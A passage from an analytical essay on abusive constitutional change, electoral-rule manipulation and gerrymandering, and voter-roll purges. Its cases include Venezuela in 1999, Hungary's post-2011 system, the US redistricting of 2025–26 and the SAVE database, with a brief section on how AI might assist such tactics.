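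Chávez therefore needed the Supreme Court's permission, and it ruled in January 1999, before he took office. *Hugo Chavez's Constitutional Legacy*, from Brookings, says the court upheld his power to call a referendum on the ground that the people's power to make a constitution is "superior" to the constitution in force. The fullest account, Allan Brewer-Carías's *The 1999 Venezuelan Constitution-Making Process as an Instrument for Framing the Development of an Authoritarian Political Regime*, says the judges allowed a referendum to consult the people but evaded the question of whether Congress first had to amend the constitution. Brewer-Carías, a constitutional lawyer, sat in the assembly as an opponent of Chávez and campaigned against its work, so his judgements are partisan, but his account of the sequence of events is detailed.

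Chávez issued the decree for the referendum on 2 February, his first day in office. He asked voters to let him decide alone how the assembly would be elected, what it would do and how long it would last. The court ruled that voters had to approve these rules, and that the assembly would remain bound by the 1961 constitution. On 25 April, 82 per cent of those who voted said yes, on a turnout below 40 per cent.

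The rules they approved strongly favored the largest group of voters. Of the 131 seats, 104 went to regional constituencies, where each voter could choose as many candidates as there were seats. Suppose a state has five seats and 65 of every 100 voters choose the same five names. Each of those candidates gets 65 votes and no rival can get more than 35, so the larger group wins all five seats. Under proportional representation, which Venezuela had normally used, it would win three.

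Another 24 seats belonged to a single national constituency, in which each voter could choose only ten names. That limit could have left 14 seats for other groups, but Chávez recommended one list of ten to voters in the eastern states and a different ten to voters in the west, and all 20 won. The remaining three seats were for indigenous peoples. Overall, the candidates Chávez supported received 65.8 per cent of the vote and 123 seats (94 per cent), by Brewer-Carías's count. Caracas Chronicles' *The Long Journey of the 1999 Constitution* (2019) gives his side 125 seats (95 per cent). A proportional system would have given him about 86, a majority, but just under two thirds.

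In August the assembly declared itself an "original" power above every existing institution. Its founding statute, quoted in Pursuit's *What's wrong with Venezuela's Constituent Assembly?*, authorized it to "limit or decide to cease the activities" of other public bodies. It set up an emergency commission that removed hundreds of judges. It also dissolved the Congress that voters had elected nine months earlier and suspended municipal elections. In October the Supreme Court reversed itself and accepted that the assembly was above the constitution, but the assembly still replaced the court two months later.

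The assembly debated the draft constitution for only 22 days. Voters approved it on 15 December with 72 per cent of the vote, on a turnout of about 44 per cent. Five days later the assembly adopted a transitional regime that voters had not seen. It used this regime to appoint a new supreme court, electoral council and chief prosecutor without the civil-society nominating committees that the new constitution required. When opponents challenged this, the new court upheld the arrangement under which its own members held office.

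Chávez did not yet fully control the courts. Human Rights Watch reports that cleaning up the judiciary had support across the political spectrum, since a 1998 survey had found that only 0.8 per cent of Venezuelans had confidence in it. The assembly selected the 20 justices of 2000 almost unanimously, and within four years half of them were voting against the government, which is why Chávez needed the packing law. By 2017, Nicolás Maduro was much less popular than Chávez had been in 1999, and the opposition had won control of the legislature. That year he convened a second constituent assembly without a referendum. According to Pursuit, he wrote the rules for its 545 seats to give far more representation to rural districts, where he was stronger, and reserved 181 seats for "sectors" of society.

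### Ecuador, Turkey, Tunisia and Hungary

The table compares Venezuela with four other countries. The Venezuelan figures come from Brewer-Carías, and the others are rounded official results. Turkey amended its constitution rather than replacing it, but the amendments changed the form of government.

| Country | Date of vote | Who controlled the text | Yes vote | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela | December 1999 | Constituent assembly, about 95% pro-government | 72% | 44% |
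| Ecuador | September 2008 | Constituent assembly, about 60% pro-government | 64% | 76% |
| Hungary | April 2011 | Fidesz's two-thirds majority in parliament | No referendum | No referendum |
| Turkey | April 2017 | Governing party and a nationalist ally in parliament | 51% | 85% |
| Tunisia | July 2022 | The president | 95% | 31% |

Ecuador followed Venezuela's path most closely. When a majority in Congress tried to block Rafael Correa's referendum in March 2007, the electoral tribunal dismissed 57 of the 100 members of Congress. Correa's party then won 80 of the 130 seats in the assembly, a much smaller majority than Chávez had in 1999.

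Turkey's government followed the amendment procedure. The amendments needed 330 of the 550 votes in parliament to go to a referendum, and they received 339. They abolished the office of prime minister, gave its powers to the president, and reduced the council that appoints and disciplines judges to 13 members. The president names four of them directly, two more are his justice minister and that minister's deputy, and parliament elects the other seven. The president may now lead a party, and if that party dominates parliament, he can control the whole council. The vote took place during a state of emergency, with many opposition politicians in prison.

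In Tunisia, Kais Saied won the presidency in 2019 with 73 per cent of the vote. He suspended parliament in July 2021 and ruled by decree. In 2022 he dissolved the council that protected judges' independence, fired 57 judges and published a constitution of his own. The lawyer who had led the drafting committee said the published text was not the one his committee had written. The constitution won 95 per cent of the vote in a referendum, but this is weak evidence of public support because most opposition parties boycotted the referendum and it had no minimum turnout.

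Hungary's Fidesz had enough votes in parliament to replace the constitution without a referendum, and did so about five weeks after introducing the bill. A clause from 1995 had required four fifths of parliament to agree on the procedure for writing a new constitution, but a two-thirds majority could amend the clause itself, and Fidesz repealed it in 2010. The party's leaders said that voters had already endorsed a new constitution by giving Fidesz such a large majority, although it had not campaigned on one.

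### Constituent power and abusive constitutionalism

The usual defence of bypassing an old constitution is the theory of constituent power, which goes back to Emmanuel Sieyès, a French clergyman and pamphleteer of 1789. On this theory, a constitution gets its authority from the people, so the people must be able to replace it. The institutions it creates, such as courts and congresses, have only delegated powers and cannot use them to restrain the people. An assembly that the people elect to write a new constitution therefore answers only to them. The argument appeals especially to voters who face a discredited elite that can block any amendment, as many Venezuelans did in 1999.

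The difficulty is in the step from the people to the assembly. A post on I-CONnect, a blog on constitutional law, points out that "the people" cannot express a will without some prior rule for determining it, and that no such rule is the natural one. In the Venezuelan election, the same ballots would have given the opposition about 45 seats under another rule, but gave it about six under the one Chávez had proposed. The theory may justify replacing a constitution, but it doesn't explain why the winners of one election, held under rules they wrote, should be free of every limit.

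In *Abusive Constitutionalism* (2013), Landau introduced that term for "the use of mechanisms of constitutional change to erode the democratic order", with Hungary, Egypt and Venezuela as examples. He describes the result as close to competitive authoritarianism. In *Constitution-Making Gone Wrong* (2013), he criticises the standard advice that a specialised assembly should write the constitution with wide public participation, because such an assembly can increase the risk of the worst outcome if one party dominates it. He also suggested that Egypt's army might be helping democracy by restraining the dominant electoral groups. The army's overthrow of the elected president in July 2013, and the military-backed dictatorship that followed, count against that suggestion.

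Colombia is a better test of his main claim. In 1991 it also replaced its constitution through an assembly that the old constitution did not provide for. But Colombians elected that assembly by proportional representation, and no party held a majority of its 70 elected seats, so the members had to compromise. They created a Constitutional Court with nine judges. The senate elects the judges from lists, and the president submits only a third of those lists. The constitution has critics, but few accuse it of entrenching a government. This suggests the distribution of seats matters more than whether the assembly respected the old amendment rules.

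Landau and Dixon later broadened the idea, writing in a reply to critics on Balkinization (2021) that abusive change can also come through ordinary laws, judicial interpretation and informal practice. The wider definition covers Venezuela's 2004 court-packing law, which changed no constitutional text. It is also harder to apply, because abusive change may happen without a formal amendment to signal it.

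Jotwell lists several safeguards that constitutional lawyers have proposed: waiting periods, supermajority votes, "eternity clauses" that forbid the amendment of certain provisions, and a doctrine that lets courts strike down constitutional amendments. Landau thinks that doctrine is difficult to use against abusive change or easy for would-be authoritarians to avoid. The Honduran case supports his doubts. The country's constitution had made the ban on re-election unamendable, but eternity clauses depend on courts to enforce them, and the loyalist judges declared the ban inapplicable.

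### Attempts that failed

In Colombia, the court did enforce the limits. President Álvaro Uribe had already secured a constitutional amendment that let him serve a second term, and in 2009 Congress approved a referendum on allowing a third. His approval was around 70 per cent, so he would probably have won it. In February 2010 the Constitutional Court struck the referendum down by seven votes to two. The judges cited illegal campaign funding and changes Congress made to the question after citizens had signed the petition for it. They also held that a third term would replace the constitution's basic design rather than amend it. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office.

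Voters can also reject such changes. In 2007, a year after winning re-election with 63 per cent of the vote, Chávez proposed changes that would have ended presidential term limits and concentrated power in the presidency. He lost the December referendum by less than two points. The opposition's vote had hardly grown, but only 4.4 million people voted yes, down from the 7.3 million who had voted for him the year before. Many of his supporters had evidently stayed at home. But a government that loses a referendum can try again while it remains in office. Brewer-Carías notes that Chávez resubmitted the end of term limits on its own in February 2009, and it passed.

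The most recent refusal was in Ecuador. President Daniel Noboa won a full term in April 2025 with about 56 per cent of the vote and clashed with the Constitutional Court over his security laws. But when he asked voters in November to approve a constituent assembly, more than 60 per cent said no. He had said little about what the new constitution would contain, and voters also rejected his other three proposals that day.

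### What AI would add

Faster drafting would help little with either a court-packing bill or a new constitution. József Szájer, one of the main drafters of Hungary's 2011 constitution, said he had written it on an iPad. Winning enough votes, in the legislature or a referendum, and finding people who will be loyal once appointed are harder than writing the text.

AI could help more with finding gaps. Lawyers looking for a way round a safeguard found the unprotected four-fifths clause in Hungary and devised the "nullification" of appointments in Venezuela. An AI system that read a whole constitution, with every related law and ruling, might find such openings more often and with fewer experts. Defenders could run the same search, but repairing a constitution usually takes a supermajority, while exploiting a gap may take only an ordinary law. The search would therefore favour attackers once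 a constitution is in force and defenders while it is still being drafted. Attackers would still need judges or officials to accept their reading of the law.

AI could also help a government screen judges. This could make capture of the lower courts easier and more complete, but would change little at the top court. Software that profiles judges from their past decisions already exists, and in 2019 France made it a crime to use such data to assess or predict the behaviour of named judges. A party choosing 12 supreme court justices hardly needs such software, since its leaders know the candidates, but screening thousands of lower-court judges takes much more work. Turkey purged its courts without powerful AI in July 2016, when its judicial council suspended 2,745 judges the day after a failed coup, but the purge removed experienced judges whom the state then struggled to replace. A government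 with better information could remove fewer people and still control the cases it cared about. It could also read every new judgment and discipline the judges who wrote unwelcome ones.

AI might also enlarge the pool of loyalists whom a government could appoint as judges. Governments usually want judges who are both loyal and able to write a competent judgment, but if AI wrote the judgments, they could appoint loyalists who lack that skill.

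How hard the result would be to reverse depends mostly on terms of office and voting thresholds, which AI does not alter. The Los Angeles Times reported in April 2026 that Orbán's allies, who were installed without AI's help, still led Hungary's Constitutional Court after his defeat. Better screening could make a small difference, because appointees sometimes change. David Souter, whom a Republican president put on the US Supreme Court in 1990, soon voted mostly with its liberals. If AI could identify candidates who would stay loyal after their patron lost office, a successor would face more resistance from the court. But Souter had written little on the disputed questions before his appointment, so AI would have had little to analyse. Candidates who knew about the screening could also tailor their writing to it.

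To compare the value of AI with the value of votes, suppose one government has 51 per cent of the seats and unlimited AI, and another has two thirds of the seats and no AI. Both face an independent court, and in both countries two thirds of the legislature can amend the constitution and appoint judges. The second government can lawfully change how judges are appointed, enlarge the court and write a new constitution, as Fidesz did in little more than a year. A later government with an ordinary majority could not undo these changes.

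Poland in 2015 is close to the other case, but without the AI, since Law and Justice held 51 per cent of the seats. With this bare majority, the party still took control of the Constitutional Tribunal. It succeeded because the president refused to swear in lawfully elected judges, and courts in Poland and Strasbourg found that it had broken the law. AI would have given the party better legal arguments and fuller files on every judge, but not the 72 further seats it needed to amend the constitution. On this comparison, two thirds of the seats are worth much more than the AI, provided that the members vote together, which Roosevelt's did not.

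The comparison holds the number of seats fixed, but a government might use AI to gain more, either by trying to persuade voters or by concentrating on a few legislators. When Mexico's judicial reform reached the Senate in 2024, the governing coalition was one vote short of two thirds. The missing vote came from an opposition senator whose family faced criminal investigations. Opponents accused him of trading his vote for protection, which he denied. Knowing which legislator might switch, and why, is of little use to a government that is 72 seats short, but it is valuable when only one more is needed.

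## Rewriting electoral rules and district boundaries

A government short of seats can also gain them without winning more votes, by changing the rules that turn votes into seats. Hungary's Fidesz rewrote the national formula in 2011. Several American states kept their formula but redrew their district boundaries in 2025 and 2026. Fidesz and the Republicans gained most from these changes, and both lost heavily in 2026. Their defeats provide evidence of how such rules perform when the parties that made them lose support.

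### Hungary's system after 2011

Hungary's old parliament had 386 members, and a district went to a second round if no candidate won more than half the vote. Fidesz cut the parliament to 199 members and abolished the second round. In each of 106 districts, the candidate with the most votes now wins, even with 35 per cent. Voters also choose a national party list, and parties that pass a 5 per cent threshold share the other 93 seats in proportion to their list totals.

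The party-list totals include some votes from the districts. Under the old system, votes for losing candidates counted towards their party's lists, so the people who cast them still had some influence. Fidesz kept that rule and added "winner compensation", which also counts a district winner's surplus votes towards their party's list.

Suppose the winner of a district gets 30,000 votes and the only other candidate gets 18,000. The winner needed 18,001 votes to take the seat, so the remaining 11,999 go to the winner's party list. All 18,000 of the loser's votes go to the loser's party list, which therefore gains 6,001 votes on the winner's list, compared with 18,000 under the old rule. In a more lopsided district, the winner's list receives more votes than the loser's. If the winner gets 40,000 votes and the loser gets 10,000, the winner's list receives 29,999 and the loser's receives 10,000.

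The table shows the largest party's share of the national list vote and of the seats. The 2010 election used the old system. The 2026 figures come from Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026), and the others are official results.

| Year | Largest party | Vote share | Seats | Seat share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | 52.7% | 263 of 386 | 68.1% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 44.9% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
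| 2018 | Fidesz | 49.3% | 133 of 199 | 66.8% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54.1% | 135 of 199 | 67.8% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53.2% | 141 of 199 | 70.9% |

The old system already favoured a clear winner, as the first row shows. Under the new one, Fidesz kept its supermajority in 2014 with a smaller share of the vote by winning 96 of the 106 districts. The left and the far-right party Jobbik had split the opposition vote, and voters no longer had a second round to unite behind one challenger. OSW, a Polish research institute, finds that the system strongly favours the winner, particularly against a fragmented opposition.

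By 2022 most of the opposition had united, but Fidesz won more than half the vote. Winner compensation may have preserved its two-thirds majority. Fidesz won only two seats more than the 133 it needed, and Ground News (2026), summarising a report in the Hungarian weekly HVG, says it would have fallen short without the rule.

Tisza, which had never before contested a parliamentary election, would have won two thirds of the seats in 2026 even without winner compensation, the research institute Political Capital found, according to Daily News Hungary. Tisza won 96 districts, so it needed only 37 of the 93 list seats to reach the two-thirds threshold of 133, and it won 45. Its share of the list seats was slightly smaller than its share of the list vote, because Fidesz had many losing district candidates and all their votes counted toward Fidesz's list.

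Priebus (2026), a political scientist, says Hungary's electoral system is designed to favour incumbents, whereas OSW stresses that it favours the winner. Both descriptions fit while Fidesz was ahead. But a bonus for the largest party protects an incumbent only while it leads, and makes its defeat worse once it falls behind. In 2026 Fidesz won 39 per cent of the vote but only 26 per cent of the seats.

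Other features did favour Fidesz in particular. The 2011 map put more voters into the average left-leaning district than into the average right-leaning one, so the left needed more votes to win a seat. In 2024 parliament moved two districts from Budapest, where Fidesz was weak, to the surrounding county, although the county's growing population was a fair reason for the change. Ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries could vote by post, while emigrants who still had an address in Hungary had to vote in person. bne IntelliNews' *Final Hungarian election results confirm supermajority for Tisza* (2026) reports that Fidesz won 84 per cent of the 336,000 postal votes. These advantages could have decided a close election, but Tisza led by more than 14 points.

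### Packing, cracking and information about voters

Gerrymandering is drawing district boundaries to benefit a party. It works because votes for a losing candidate and a winner's surplus votes don't help elect anyone (unless they also count toward party-list seats, as in Hungary). A map-drawer can *pack* opposing voters into a few districts that they win by huge margins, or *crack* them by spreading them over many districts where they narrowly lose.

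Suppose a party has 225 supporters among 500 voters and can draw five districts of 100 voters each. If it spreads its supporters evenly, it has 45 in each district and loses all five. If it puts 51 in each of four districts and the other 21 in the fifth, it wins four seats out of five with 45 per cent of the vote.

Such thin margins are risky because the party may have misjudged some voters, or some may change their minds. If it wants a cushion of 60 supporters in each district it expects to win, it has enough for only three districts. The table shows what happens if the party then loses two supporters in every district.

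| Map | Supporters in each district | Seats | Seats after a two-point swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 45, 45, 45, 45, 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Thin | 51, 51, 51, 51, 21 | 4 | 0 |
| Safe | 60, 60, 60, 23, 22 | 3 | 3 |

If the chance of such a swing is p, the party wins an average of 4(1 − p) seats with the thin map and three with the safe map. The thin map therefore yields more seats on average only if p is below one in four.

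Map-drawers face this choice because they cannot place every voter at will. If they could, they could put 56 supporters in each of four districts and the one left over in the fifth, and they would win four seats even after the swing. In practice, districts have to be connected pieces of territory, and hardly any place is 99 per cent hostile to a large party.

In *Optimal Gerrymandering* (2008), the economists John Friedman and Richard Holden model a map-drawer who has only a rough signal of how each voter leans and faces no geographic limits. They found that cracking is never the best strategy. The map-drawer does best to put the most reliable supporters in one district, in a group just large enough to carry it, and fill the rest with the most hostile opponents, whose votes are then wasted. The next district combines the next most reliable supporters with the next most hostile opponents,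 and so on.

They also showed that a map-drawer with more precise information wins more seats on average. Better information cannot lower that average, because the map-drawer could always ignore it and draw the old map.

How much better predictions of voters' choices help a party draw districts depends on which errors they remove. If each voter's choice is close to a coin toss and independent of everyone else's, the party's share in a district of n voters has a standard deviation of about 0.5/√n. That is five percentage points for 100 voters, but less than a tenth of a point for 300,000, roughly the number who vote in a US House district. Mistakes about individuals therefore almost cancel out in a real district. The party needs a cushion of expected votes to protect against errors that many voters share, such as a national change of mood or the return of a whole group to its former party,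 and more detailed data on each voter does much less to reduce those.

### The American redistricting of 2025–26

State legislatures draw most of the maps for the US House of Representatives, usually once a decade after the census. In the summer of 2025, Donald Trump called on Texas to redraw its map early to help protect a narrow Republican majority. Democratic legislators walked out for over two weeks to delay a vote, but in August Texas adopted a map meant to win Republicans five more seats. A lower federal court found that the legislature had probably sorted voters by race, but the Supreme Court let Texas use the map anyway, as KIOS's *After Texas ruling, Trump and Republicans head to 2026* (2025) reports. California's voters responded to Texas's map by approving one meant to win Democrats five more seats, and Missouri, North Carolina and Ohio adopted maps that favoured Republicans.

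Courts had long read Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 as requiring, in some places, districts in which minority voters could elect the candidate they preferred. Louisiana drew a second majority-Black district to comply. In April 2026, the Supreme Court struck the district down in *Louisiana v. Callais* and held that compliance with Section 2 could not justify the state's use of race. Most Black voters in the South support Democrats, so the ruling let Republican legislatures there help their party by breaking up districts that the Act had protected. The Court had already ruled in 2019 that federal courts could not hear claims of partisan gerrymandering, so few federal grounds for challenging a map remained.

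Tennessee, Louisiana and Alabama then drew new maps, and Florida adopted one in May. Tennessee split Memphis among three districts. The Supreme Court allowed Alabama to redraw its 2nd District, although a lower court had found that the new lines gave candidates preferred by Black voters "zero chance of winning there", according to NPR's *A blue wave helped offset for now a falling tally* (2026).

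Legislators and courts stopped some redistricting efforts. CBS News' *Did Republican efforts to redistrict the House turn into a dummymander?* reports that Republican senators in Indiana and South Carolina rejected new maps, courts blocked Missouri's, and Virginia's supreme court threw out a Democratic map that voters had approved.

In June, WTOP News' *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (2026) reported that Republicans hoped to gain up to 16 seats from redistricting and Democrats up to six. Axios' *How Republicans made the House harder for Democrats to win* (2026) estimated that Democrats would have needed to improve on Kamala Harris's 2024 margins by 3.1 points to win a House majority under the old maps, and by 4.9 points under the new ones. *Trump's redistricting wars are not over yet*, from the Democratic-leaning outlet The Downballot, gives 4.5 points for the maps that states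 finally used, without Missouri's. The new maps could therefore have decided control of the House in a close election.

In the election on 3 November, Democrats won the national House vote by about 14 points and took at least 257 of the 435 seats. The Pulse of NH's *Who won the redistricting war?* lists 15 seats that Republicans had redrawn to flip. Democrats held at least 11 of them. Republicans won two, one in Memphis and one around Dallas, and a Louisiana seat went to a December runoff. Many commentators called the new maps "dummymanders", gerrymanders that end up helping the other side.

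That verdict compares the results with what Republicans had hoped for. The effect of the new maps is the difference between the results and what the old maps would have produced. In *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, Rakich (2026) estimates that Republicans won several more seats than they would have under the 2024 maps. This estimate assumes that people would have voted the same way within the old lines, which may be wrong. Cliff Albright of Black Voters Matter, an advocacy group, told NPR that anger about gerrymandering had brought Black voters to the polls in the South, where Alabama's 2nd District re-elected its Black Democratic congressman. If he is right, the redrawing also hurt Republicans at the polls in a way the estimate misses.

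Texas Republicans redrew the state's congressional map in 2025, hoping to increase their seats from 25 to 30 of the 38, but they won only 24. In *How Texas Republicans’ 2025 congressional gerrymander fell short*, Birenbaum (2026) attributes this to their expectation that Latino voters who had moved towards Trump in 2024 would also vote for other Republicans. In the Houston-area 9th District, which Trump had carried by 20 points, the Democrat won by 15. The map still favoured Republicans, as Democrats won about 53 per cent of the statewide House vote but only 37 per cent of the seats. However, seven Republicans won by less than five points, so the party could have lost several more seats with a slightly larger swing to the Democrats.

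North Carolina's 2025 map failed to protect Republicans. It had 11 Republican-leaning districts with advantages of 9.7 to 19 points, which The Assembly, a local news outlet, called nearly insurmountable. Democrats won eight of them and, with recounts pending in two races, led the delegation by 11 seats to three. RedState's *The 'Dummymanders Hurt Republicans' Narrative Takes Another Hit* (2026) quotes Rakich's calculation that Republicans would have won 10 of the 14 seats if the Democrats' margin had been five points smaller in every race. As with the thin map in the example, a small change in the vote would have changed which party led the delegation. But since Democrats rarely win by 14 points nationally, the map could still serve Republicans well in 2028 and 2030.

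Wisconsin's former legislative map was more robust. In 2026, under a fairer map adopted in 2024, Democrats won the state assembly by 53 seats to 46. Harvard's Election Law Clinic and the legal group Law Forward applied the 2026 vote to the earlier map and found that Republicans would have held the assembly by 61 to 38 (reported in Truthout, *Wisconsin’s Former GOP Gerrymandered Maps Would Have Blocked Democratic “Blue Wave”*, 2026). Law Forward campaigns against gerrymandering, and the analysis cannot account for the different candidates who might have run, but a 23-seat gap is too wide for either to explain. The old map made most districts uncompetitive, so it could have withstood a statewide Democratic victory of about eight points.

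### Detecting a gerrymander with simulated maps

A large gap between votes and seats can arise even when nobody has rigged the map. In Massachusetts, Republicans often win about a third of the vote and none of the nine House seats. A team led by the mathematician Moon Duchin showed that in some past elections, Republican voters were spread so evenly that no map could have given the party a seat.

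Researchers test an official map for partisan bias by comparing it with many maps drawn without partisan aims. They first turn the legal requirements into rules a computer can follow, such as equal populations, connected and compact districts, and few divided counties. One common method starts with any valid map, merges two neighbouring districts, splits the merged area at random into two new districts of equal population, and repeats this thousands of times. The researchers then use precinct-level votes from a real election to count how many seats each party would have won on each map. If the official map favours the party that drew it more than almost all the simulated maps do, geography and the legal rules are unlikely to explain the difference.

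Experts compared North Carolina's 2016 map, which gave Republicans 10 of 13 seats, with thousands of alternatives and found it unusually favorable to Republicans. Justice Elena Kagan described the evidence in her dissent from the Supreme Court's 2019 decision on the map. One expert had a computer draw 3,000 maps using the state's own criteria, except partisan advantage, and every one would have elected at least one more Democrat. Another expert drew 24,518 maps using more general criteria, and over 99 per cent of them would also have elected at least one more Democrat.

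The method still requires human judgement. Experts can disagree about which rules to program and how strictly to apply them, and those choices affect which maps count as typical. The method also does not establish how unusual a map must be before it is unlawful. Since 2019 the evidence has mattered mainly in state courts, and only in states whose law restricts partisan maps.

### Precision and fragility

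AI would do little to make gerrymandering easier. Map-drawers have used specialised software for decades, and one consultant, Adam Kincaid, drew the 2025 Texas map. The obstacle for Republicans in Indiana was a shortage of votes in the state senate.

AI could help a gerrymander turn the same votes into more seats, but only if it reduced the forecasting errors that affect many voters at once. Missing data was not the main cause of the failure in Texas. Off the Kuff's *So how did the Republicans’ redistricting effort go?*, a post on a Texas political blog, notes that two of the five target districts would have been toss-ups under the voting patterns of 2018. Kincaid said afterwards that the maps would have performed "if existing trends continued". Anyone who looked at an older election could have seen the risk, and Republicans accepted it because they wanted five more seats. A more precise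 model of the 2024 electorate might even have encouraged them to leave smaller safety margins.

Careful map-drawers would use AI to find a map that preserves their party's advantage across many possible elections, rather than the one that wins the most seats in a single forecast. A system could test many millions of maps against hundreds of scenarios, including a Democratic landslide and a reversal among Latino voters, and choose one that works in nearly all of them. The map with 56 supporters in each of four districts shows what better sorting of voters could achieve, although geography would usually prevent such an exact split. The system could also search for a map that favours the party drawing it but falls just within the normal range of simulated maps, which would make the gerrymander harder to prove in a state court. Opponents and independent commissions could run these programs too,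 but they would gain little from them where no court will hear the case.

Redrawing maps more often would also help, because one election is easier to forecast than five. But the Texas map was only 14 months old when voters used it, and its assumptions had already failed. The overall gain in completeness is therefore likely to be modest, and would be largest for parties willing to give up a seat or two for safety.

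Those safer maps would also be harder to reverse. Wisconsin's legislators had no reason to replace the map that kept them in office, and their opponents could not win enough districts to replace it themselves. The state supreme court struck down the map in 2023, after liberal candidates won a majority on the court through statewide elections, which redistricting does not affect. Fragile maps can be reversed sooner. Besides losing House seats in 2026, Republicans lost the power to pass new maps in seven states, by The Downballot's count.

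In Hungary, changing the electoral law requires a two-thirds majority. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) counts around 60 laws with this requirement. Tisza can carry out its plan to replace the electoral law because the existing formula turned its 53 per cent of the vote into 71 per cent of the seats. If it had won only 120 seats, it could have formed a government but would have had to face the next election under Fidesz's rules.

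## Voter roll purges and automated record matching

A party can also change who votes in its districts. In most democracies people must be on the electoral roll to cast an ordinary ballot, so whoever deletes entries has some power over who can vote. Officials in the United States and India now make many of these decisions with software that compares the roll with other databases, and judges in both countries spent much of 2026 ruling on the results.

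### When maintenance becomes a purge

Voter rolls go out of date because people die, or move and register again without cancelling the old entry. In 2012 the Pew Center on the States, a research body, estimated that about 24 million US registrations, one in eight, were invalid or significantly inaccurate. These included registrations for 1.8 million dead people, and 2.75 million people were registered in more than one state. Because of old entries, postal ballots go to the wrong houses and losing candidates have a reason to allege fraud.

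Voter roll maintenance becomes a purge when officials remove names in bulk on evidence too weak to show that each person is ineligible, or leave too little time to correct mistakes before a vote. Critics use the word for almost any large removal, but striking off 100,000 people whose death certificates match the roll is maintenance. The US National Voter Registration Act of 1993 is meant to allow maintenance while preventing purges. A state may remove someone for moving only if the voter confirms the move, or ignores a notice and then fails to vote in two federal general elections in a row. The Act also bars states from removing voters "systematically" in the 90 days before a federal election.

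### How record matching works

Record matching means comparing databases to decide whether two entries refer to the same person. Officials choose which fields to compare. A Social Security number identifies almost everyone uniquely, but public rolls leave it out, so matching often relies on name and date of birth.

The next step is to weigh the agreements. The standard method, which the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published in 1969, gives each field two probabilities. The first, m, is the chance that the field agrees if the records belong to one person, and the second, u, is the chance that it agrees if they belong to two. Agreement multiplies the odds of a true match by m/u. Sex agrees by chance half the time, so a match on sex at most doubles the odds. A full birth date, with 50 possible years, agrees by chance about once in 18,250 comparisons, so a match on it can multiply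 the odds by more than 17,000.

Officials then set a threshold above which they treat two records as one person. A low threshold produces more false matches, which join records of two different people, and a high one produces more missed matches, which fail to connect two records of the same person. An eligible voter can lose their registration through a false match when officials are looking for duplicates, or through a missed match when voters have to show a link to an older roll.

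Even an accurate check flags mostly the wrong people when those it is looking for are rare. Suppose a million registered voters include 100 noncitizens, and a check correctly classifies 99 per cent of both citizens and noncitizens. It would flag 99 noncitizens and 9,999 citizens.

How officials handle a flagged voter therefore matters as much as the matching. They can keep the voter on the roll while they investigate, or they can write to the voter and remove anyone who does not reply. The second rule puts the burden of proof on the voter, who can lose their registration because a letter went to an old address.

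### The coincidence problem

In a large file, two records with the same name and full date of birth can belong to different people, because there are so many pairs to compare. Five hundred people with the same name form 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. If their birth dates are spread evenly over 50 years, there are 18,250 possible dates, so about seven pairs (124,750 / 18,250 ≈ 6.8) will share one by chance. With 1,000 people the number rises to about 27, because doubling the group roughly quadruples the pairs. Coincidences are more common in real files because people with the same first name tend to be close in age, as names go in and out of fashion.

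In *One Person, One Vote* (2020), Goel, Meredith and colleagues used this arithmetic to estimate how many Americans voted twice in 2012. Their data was a commercial file of 126 million vote records, in which about three million pairs shared a first name, last name and date of birth. For each name, they calculated how many such pairs would occur by chance, given the name's popularity and the ages of the people who have it, and subtracted that from the number observed. In the example, nine matching pairs would suggest about two double voters, without revealing which two. The estimate for a single name is unreliable, because chance alone could easily produce nine pairs, but these errors mostly cancel out over millions of names.

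"One Person, One Vote" estimates that about one voter in 4,000 cast two ballots, and that 97 per cent of the votes sharing a name and birth date came from different people. The true rate may be lower, because if a poll worker ticks the wrong line, someone who has moved away can appear to have voted in both places. An error rate of 1.3 per cent would explain every apparent double vote, and a comparison with poll books in Philadelphia suggested that such errors explain at least some of them.

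Goel and colleagues also studied Crosscheck, a programme run from Kansas in which states compared their rolls to find people registered in more than one state. Its data also showed whether the last four digits of the Social Security numbers matched, which narrowed the records to roughly 26,000 known duplicate registrations. Fewer than 10 of these had been used to vote twice. In more than 2,500 cases, the voter had used only the older registration.

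Indiana had told its local officials to cancel a registration whenever a newer one in another state had the same name and birth date. From these figures, Goel and colleagues concluded that the rule would impede about 300 legitimate votes for each double vote it prevented. The rule wrongly assumed that people vote where they registered last. A student who registers at college but still votes at home would lose the registration they use. Better matching would not have solved this, because the registrations in these pairs did belong to the same person. A federal appeals court upheld an order against Indiana's rule in 2019, largely because it removed voters without the notice that federal law requires. Crosscheck stopped operating the same year.

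### The expanded SAVE system

Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements, or SAVE, is a federal database that agencies have used for about 40 years to check whether immigrants qualify for benefits. In 2025, after an executive order from Donald Trump, the Department of Homeland Security linked it to Social Security records, which cover most Americans, and let states upload whole voter rolls. Boston 25 News' *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* reports that at least 67 million registrations have been scanned.

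SAVE's main weakness is old data. Someone who became a citizen after getting a Social Security number can still appear in the records as a noncitizen, so the software may match the right person but report the wrong citizenship status. Officials in Travis County, Texas, investigated 97 voters whom SAVE had flagged and found that at least 10 per cent, and probably up to 21 per cent, were citizens. Most of the flags there may have been correct, but that is a high error rate for a list that can lead to people losing their vote. NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters* (2026) describes a Texan who lost his registration after missing the deadline to prove his citizenship. He had to show county officials a renewed passport to get it back.

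The administration says that states have a duty to keep noncitizens off their rolls and that a flag only starts an inquiry. Its lawyers told the court that only a small number of naturalised citizens might have inaccurate records, according to the news site Zeale. In June 2026, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked the expanded system, ruling that it broke several laws, including privacy laws. The Supreme Court voted six to three on 25 September to suspend her ruling. CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* reports that the majority thought the challengers' claims would probably fail, because federal law requires the government to answer states' questions about citizenship. In dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson gave more weight to the harm of disenfranchising even a few lawful voters.

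The order did not settle whether the system is legal. It also came within the 90-day period before the midterms, but the administration argues that the 90-day limit does not cover noncitizens who should never have been registered (Texas Public Radio, *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks*, 2026).

### The Justice Department's demands for state rolls

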